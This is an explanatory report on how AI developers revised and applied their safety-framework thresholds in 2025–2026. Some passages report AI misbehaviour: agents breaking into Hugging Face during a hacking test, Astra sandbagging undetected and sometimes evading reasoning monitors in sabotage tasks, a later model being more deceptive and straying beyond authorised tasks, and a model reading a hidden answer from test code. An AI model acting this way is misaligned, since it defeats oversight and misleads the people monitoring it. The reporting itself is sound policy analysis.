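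Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that language. For each threshold, a table in the new version lists what Anthropic plans to do and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, but Anthropic promises only to carry out its own plans.

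The industry recommendations can differ greatly from Anthropic's own plans. At the threshold for automated AI research, the recommendations call for security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, including states, from stealing a model, while Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious research projects on security.

Version 3.0 also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the total risk from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. These reports can cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally, which earlier reports on individual releases could easily miss.

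In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay under two conditions. If a model crosses the research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both promises depend on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

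### The argument for dropping it

Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He thinks a commitment works when a company can meet it with effort. The level 3 requirements pushed many teams to cooperate on protection against jailbreaks, which he doubts they would have done otherwise.

The next level had the opposite effect. Readers generally took it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years. Work on the requirements lost its urgency because nobody expected to meet them.

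The requirements also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces the company to stop, staff are under pressure to find that it has not. Banks that calculate their own risk weights have the same incentive. One remedy is to remove the consequence, and another is to have someone else make the judgment, as bank supervisors partly do. Version 3.0 took a small step toward the second remedy by providing for outside reviews of some Risk Reports.

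Karnofsky also argues that if Anthropic paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he expects a long period in which Anthropic can't prove its models either safe or dangerous. During that period, outsiders would probably regard a pause as a false alarm.

### The critics and GovAI

Critics' main complaint was that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Few wanted it to pause merely because it had once said it would. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collected examples of this reliance. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had replied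 that the conditions were "very clear". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that staff had used the commitments to recruit people and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions and had an escape clause. The 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz points out that even this broader clause applied only in response to a competitor, whereas Anthropic is now willing to go first. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, conceded that the company had earlier presented its commitments as much firmer than they were and deserved criticism for it.

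Mowshowitz also doubts that public goals can replace commitments. The old policy worked, to the extent that it did, because breaking it would have embarrassed the company. Karnofsky relies on embarrassment too, but he objects when people treat every revision as a betrayal. These positions are hard to combine, because a company that can lower its goals without criticism has little reason to struggle to meet them. Chris Painter of METR worried separately that without a threshold that halts development, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

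Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, changed their minds about the new version as they studied it. Their first reaction, described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was mostly negative because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than some other critics because they had never expected the company to pause. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use.

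They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, but thought Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They also warned that other companies might weaken their policies without adding Risk Reports, and that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework".

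Williams and Freund's preference for openness is reasonable if a pause was not a realistic option. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify that, because the company never reached the point where its old policy would have required a pause.

### Redefining the thresholds

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording, still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), covered models that could "significantly" help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19. A model therefore has to give more help to cross the threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive. Anthropic measures uplift against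 a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not rise as models improve.

The threshold for automated AI research changed more often.

| From | A model or group of models crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | it can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic (AI R&D-4), or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute (AI R&D-5) |
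| February 2026 | it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | it can replace those staff, or progress is also twice as fast as the fastest extended pace before AI helped significantly |

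On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required subjective judgments. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that duty. The difficulty may have affected the timing of the rewrite, but it did not start it, since Thomas dates the first discussions to January 2025.

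The February wording could have meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling the amount of work researchers get done, which are different things. Anthropic chose the pace of progress, and its example shows how much doubling it requires.

1. In a normal year, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. Effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold.
2. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.
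3. Doubled progress means fitting those two years into one, so effective compute must grow 81-fold in a year.

Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so that effective compute grows 9-fold. Two years' progress in one year would then require 81-fold growth, since 18-fold growth would be only about 1.3 years' progress. More productive researchers may not be enough to reach that. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient in a year. With the usual tripling of computing power, effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' improvement in one.

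In July, version 3.4 raised the threshold again. Suppose that chips become scarce and progress without AI tools would slow to 3-fold a year, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. The tools would then fit two years' worth of progress into one, which was enough to meet the doubling test in April. It is not enough under the July version, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that such a trend might just be a continuation of the existing one, whereas the threshold was meant to identify self-reinforcing progress. The company admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

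Under the policy, the doubling can be one that Anthropic observes or one it expects. It crosses the threshold by this route only if Anthropic also finds it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

### November 2026: the threshold met by expectation

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The second report, in August 2026, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 gives about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2.

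METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not yet done so. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

A broader METR study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The study drew on about eleven weeks of access to internal data and on staff interviews. METR's range was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In the policy's example, that range would mean between 17-fold and 729-fold growth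 a year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the documents for its planned stock market listing. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also said that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing.

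On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said the company did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about the pace of research across several.

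Counting expectations makes sense because measured progress reflects research that a company has already done, and a threshold that waited for it would give its warning too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers move faster.

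The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Nine months after Anthropic separated its thresholds from the promise to pause, it declared one met, although its own measurements did not yet clearly show this. But companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose risks, and investors may see rapid progress as good news.

### The duties at the research threshold

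Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop or slow its research, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The policy lists five things that the company plans to do:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems
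- examine its models systematically for harmful tendencies
- find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them
- report on all of this in Risk Reports, with at least one outside review

Some parts of the plan required little new work because Anthropic had started or finished them before November. It had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met its jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards.

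The effect on the company's other promises is less clear. The conditional promise to delay and the rule on outside reviews of heavily redacted reports apply to "highly capable" models. The policy defines these as models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the research threshold. In November Anthropic said its overall progress met the threshold, but it did not name a model that did. It could argue that neither rule applies yet, although the promise to delay also covers a model that it will "imminently develop". In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

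## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied and revised their thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Ten weeks before Anthropic declared its research threshold met, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the highest level in its safety framework. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI's framework still required a halt in development at this level, at least until OpenAI had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI paused part of the work and released the model two days after the announcement.

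### Four levels become two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, kept only the top two of the four risk levels in the company's 2023 framework.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Areas | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
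| Condition for release | Risk is medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk is high or lower after safeguards | At Critical, safeguards must also sufficiently minimize the risk during development |

OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no practical part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that every decent model would now rate at least medium, but thought the full scale had helped people compare how dangerous models were.

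Dropping "medium" also removed the old standard for release. The 2023 rule required a model's remaining risk to fall within a level that OpenAI had described in advance. Under the 2025 rule, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI had a fair reason to change the method, because it had been repeating its capability tests on models with safeguards, and a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer a more persistent user.

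The two remaining levels have clearer definitions than before. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

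Models rated High need security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described controls in detail only for the High standard and expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical.

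OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and decided that persuasion did not qualify. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the 2023 Critical level had covered a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests.

A new clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would be hard to satisfy without detailed knowledge of the competitor's safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its decisions about Astra.

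### Five times the pace of 2024

The framework's clearest number is in its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can cross it in either of two ways:

- it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which OpenAI gives no number
- it causes a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months

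OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. At the 2024 pace, the same step would have taken about 20 weeks.

This threshold is much higher than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, doubled progress means effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, while fivefold progress would mean it grows about 59,000-fold (9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9). The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures the time between generations of models, not effective compute, and uses 2024 as its baseline.

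The numeric test is also slow because the pace must last several months. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, a company would already have made 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and relies on the other test for earlier warning. It does not explain why it chose a multiple of five.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Staff can compare a model with an engineer more directly than they can recognise a superhuman scientist, but they still have to decide which tasks to use for the comparison.

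### A second framework for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It covers risks above California's minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach, keeps its minimum of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is at least 20 times California's minimum for deaths and 100 times its minimum for damage.

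The capability thresholds hardly changed. The legal framework has three tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and the upper two largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. The lowest tier covers limited help, much as the discarded lower levels did. Harmful manipulation is also a risk category again, although OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory. The law thus led OpenAI to restore part of what it had removed a year earlier, but did not require it to set a number.

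The legal framework also explains how OpenAI handles doubt. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025.

### August 2026: Critical could not be ruled out

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capabilities in February 2026. In June the Trump administration asked it to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The administration made this request before any model had been rated Critical.

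That summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. After the incident, it paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure.

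On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, continued other work on the model, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk.

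OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that many other tasks involving Astra were waiting for more secure systems. If monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation it covered.

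The threshold was only one cause of these delays. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the uncertainty about Astra led to the stricter controls and extra monitoring of 7 August. OpenAI attributed the overall slowdown to both. Without the break-in, the threshold might have delayed less work.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It had expected to do so before any model became Critical, but Astra may already have reached that level.

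### The evidence for the designation

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical, the company's first such designation in any area. A model reaches the cyber threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

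OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two tests in the table come from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how software functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
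| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Completing long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

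The most direct evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some normal defences, so they gave Astra the official release, and it broke out of that in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

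These results show that Astra could sometimes do what the definition describes, but they do not clearly show that it could do so in "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one test. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the more cautious interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said the Critical cyber threshold sounded "extremely high", but within 17 months OpenAI judged that a model had reached it.

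### Pass marks from expert surveys

OpenAI also sets numbers in advance for many of its automated tests. A model that reaches one of these numbers may have crossed a capability threshold, but staff consider other evidence before deciding whether it has. The Astra system card shows how the company chose some of the numbers for biology.

In one test, a model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better. OpenAI called setting the mark "difficult" and chose 9.40 after considering a simpler prediction method, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13, which was too high to meet the mark.

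OpenAI retired two earlier tests whose marks came from a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgment. In one, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and the mark was 30 percent. Exactly one of the five was right each time. This was meant to be hidden, but some versions of the model inferred it from a variable name in the test software. With that information, a model could score 20 percent by guessing, which left little room between chance and the mark. The other test required a model to beat a free DNA design program 90 percent of the time. OpenAI dropped it partly because another computer model did the scoring, so a high score might not have meant that the DNA would work in a laboratory.

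Expert surveys are a reasonable way to choose such numbers when nobody has observed the harm. But the experts were judging how a test score relates to a dangerous ability, and there are no past attacks to check their answers against. The tests also don't last long, which adds to the problem because each replacement needs a new cutoff score.

Astra solved 32 of 41 real problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. This result was below the company's High threshold for self-improvement.

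### A managed release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out Critical capabilities. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying users got it over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI withheld the full cyber capabilities from ordinary users. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added automated systems that block dangerous answers. When tested with attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI let a small group of testers use the model for more advanced cyber work and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In tests of writing demonstration attacks, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks under the ordinary rules and 92 percent under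 Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI also had to guard against the model acting on its own. To test for this, it recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face incident, using decoy targets and switching off the usual safeguards. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. A second layer of protection monitors the model's written reasoning and can stop a task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol, but its monitoring had become less reliable.

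### Whether the threshold held

As a model approached the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI kept the definition it had published in April 2025, and it applied that definition in September 2026. It declared the threshold crossed even though the evidence left room to argue otherwise.

OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra, and it restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated the model Critical. This can be reconciled with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. By the time of the designation, OpenAI had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. However, it was still defining some of its security requirements in the weeks when it could not rule out the Critical level. If it had treated that doubt as crossing the threshold, as it had with earlier models, the framework would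 have supported a broader halt in early August.

The threshold therefore led to a partial pause and then a managed release. It probably made OpenAI spend more on security and limit what the public could do with the model. The case does not show whether OpenAI would keep a finished model off the market for long, because the company judged its safeguards sufficient within four weeks.

In the autumn, OpenAI was still rewriting its main safety document because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured argument for safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and described a framework for this as still in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November,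 still sorted its tests by High and Critical. The staff who apply the thresholds may also have changed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

OpenAI has also called for thresholds that all leading developers would share, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text, but did not specify the exact threshold. This measure would be easy to compare between models, but like training compute, it would be only a proxy for danger.

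### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons other than a capability threshold. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

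Like xAI's honesty score, the standard concerned what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI could release a highly capable model by restricting access and blocking dangerous answers, but those measures help less with a model that deceives its own users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, a second version on 4 February 2025 and a third on 22 September 2025. The second added levels for deceptive models, based on whether a model could reason and conceal its actions well enough to undermine human control. The third added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion, a similar danger, from its own framework.

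Google DeepMind also reworded its thresholds to reflect risk more directly. Its 2024 biosecurity level depended only on how much a model helps a non-expert, whereas its September 2025 cyber level also depends on expected harm, which combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold below each critical capability level. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead applied stronger safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. An alert gives a company time to prepare only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the progress models make between tests.

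## Attempts to calculate AI thresholds from estimated risk, 2024 to 2026

AI companies have not shown how much harm they would expect from a model just below one of their capability thresholds. In June 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed a method for working this out. Two years later Anterola and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They arrived at a dollar figure for cyberattacks but no figure for biological weapons, and used a different method for automated AI research.

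### From accepted harm to a capability

The 2024 method has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, stated as a probability and a severity of harm.
2. Model how a capability could lead to that harm, including who would misuse it and what else they would need.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the accepted risk. This is the capability threshold.

Radiation experts divided an accepted risk by the risk per sievert, and a company could set an AI threshold in a similar way. In an invented example, a company accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that 50 people a year seriously attempt one, each with a one in a million chance of success. The model may then add 2 in a million to each person's chance, since 50 times 2 in a million is 1 in 10,000. The threshold is the capability that triples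 an attacker's chance. If 500 people try, the allowed increase is a tenth as large. The company would have to guess the number of attackers and know what test score corresponds to a tripled chance.

Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, without asking how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict if, for example, few attackers can access the model. A common unit such as expected deaths would also let a company apply the same risk limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

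The accepted risk is hard to justify too. Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied each other's numbers. Many accept a yearly risk of 1 in a million for the death of an individual, but the accepted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Shipping regulators, a rare exception, used aviation's safety record and company revenues to calculate how much benefit justifies one death. This method would work less well for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

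Koessler and colleagues did not want decisions to rest on risk estimates alone. They pointed out that AI has a short accident history and that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from calling whatever result it gets acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

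They therefore recommended using the estimates alongside expert judgment and other considerations. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold that looked too lenient if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how uncertain the estimates are, but it gives companies back much of the discretion that a fixed limit was meant to remove.

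### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

They apply it to ten kinds of cyberattack, subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the results. They then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's online service counts as 1. Publishing the model's weights counts as 2, because users can then remove the safeguards. Restricting access to vetted customers counts as 0.001 to 0.09, depending on how easily each kind of attacker could pose as a legitimate customer.

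The baseline is an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The authors divided this among the ten kinds of attack, choosing values that add up to the total. One kind is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the calculation is:

1. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, at $4 million each, which costs $100 billion.
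2. The model leads to 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000.
3. Of these, 60 percent succeed, which makes 3,000 more successful attacks.
4. At $4 million each, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

Adding the other nine kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion. The table shows how the total changes with the type of release and the estimated cost of cybercrime. The 90 percent confidence interval for that cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

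| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range for the low and high baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with public weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

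The authors compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what open online access allows to bring the total below that figure. The authors acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and their total covers a year of mostly small crimes. They also guessed the release factors, so the table cannot show that vetting customers would be enough.

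### Changing one assumption

The 60 percent success rate comes from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs. An earlier evaluation found three completions in ten, and using that lower rate would halve the $12 billion figure.

The paper's second estimate of the same success rate is 8.4 percent, calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, such as getting into the network and moving through it. At that rate, the added harm from ransomware is only $1.7 billion. The paper describes the sevenfold difference as an open question.

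The $12 billion estimate also counts only the 5,000 extra attempts, which assumes that the model doesn't help the criminals behind the other 50,000. If they also succeeded 60 percent of the time, there would be 33,000 successful attacks, compared with 25,000 without the model, and the added harm would be $32 billion. Changing one assumption at a time therefore gives estimates from $1.7 billion to $32 billion for a single kind of attack.

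The total for open online access stays far above $1 billion in each case, mainly because of phishing and other low-skill crime, which makes up 73 percent of it. Defenders can also use AI against such crime, which the main calculation doesn't include. If AI defences cancelled three quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The low-skill crimes also make the calculation a poor guide for setting a capability threshold. According to the paper's figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year. If society would accept at most $1 billion, much weaker models would already need stronger safeguards.

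The paper proposes stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. It bases this threshold on the fact that no model before 2026 had done so, not on the dollar figures. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, it requires the statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero. But the bound it uses is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each run would cross the threshold in about 10 percent of evaluations with ten runs, and in 63 percent of evaluations with a hundred. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs, which the paper says evaluators should fix in advance.

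A shared test would still have the practical advantage of holding different companies' models to the same threshold. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in ten runs, and OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy required no response to the result. The proposed threshold would have covered both models.

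### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Researchers can check their assumptions about cyberattacks against crime surveys and breach reports, but Anterola and colleagues had no comparable data on sophisticated biological attacks for any of the three numbers in the formula. Such attempts are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these numbers but can't test the estimates against past attacks.

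The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI models currently help most with the stages that depend on information. If the physical stages together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, even perfect planning cannot raise the overall chance above that. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a physical stage, and automated laboratories and biological design tools are making some of those stages easier.

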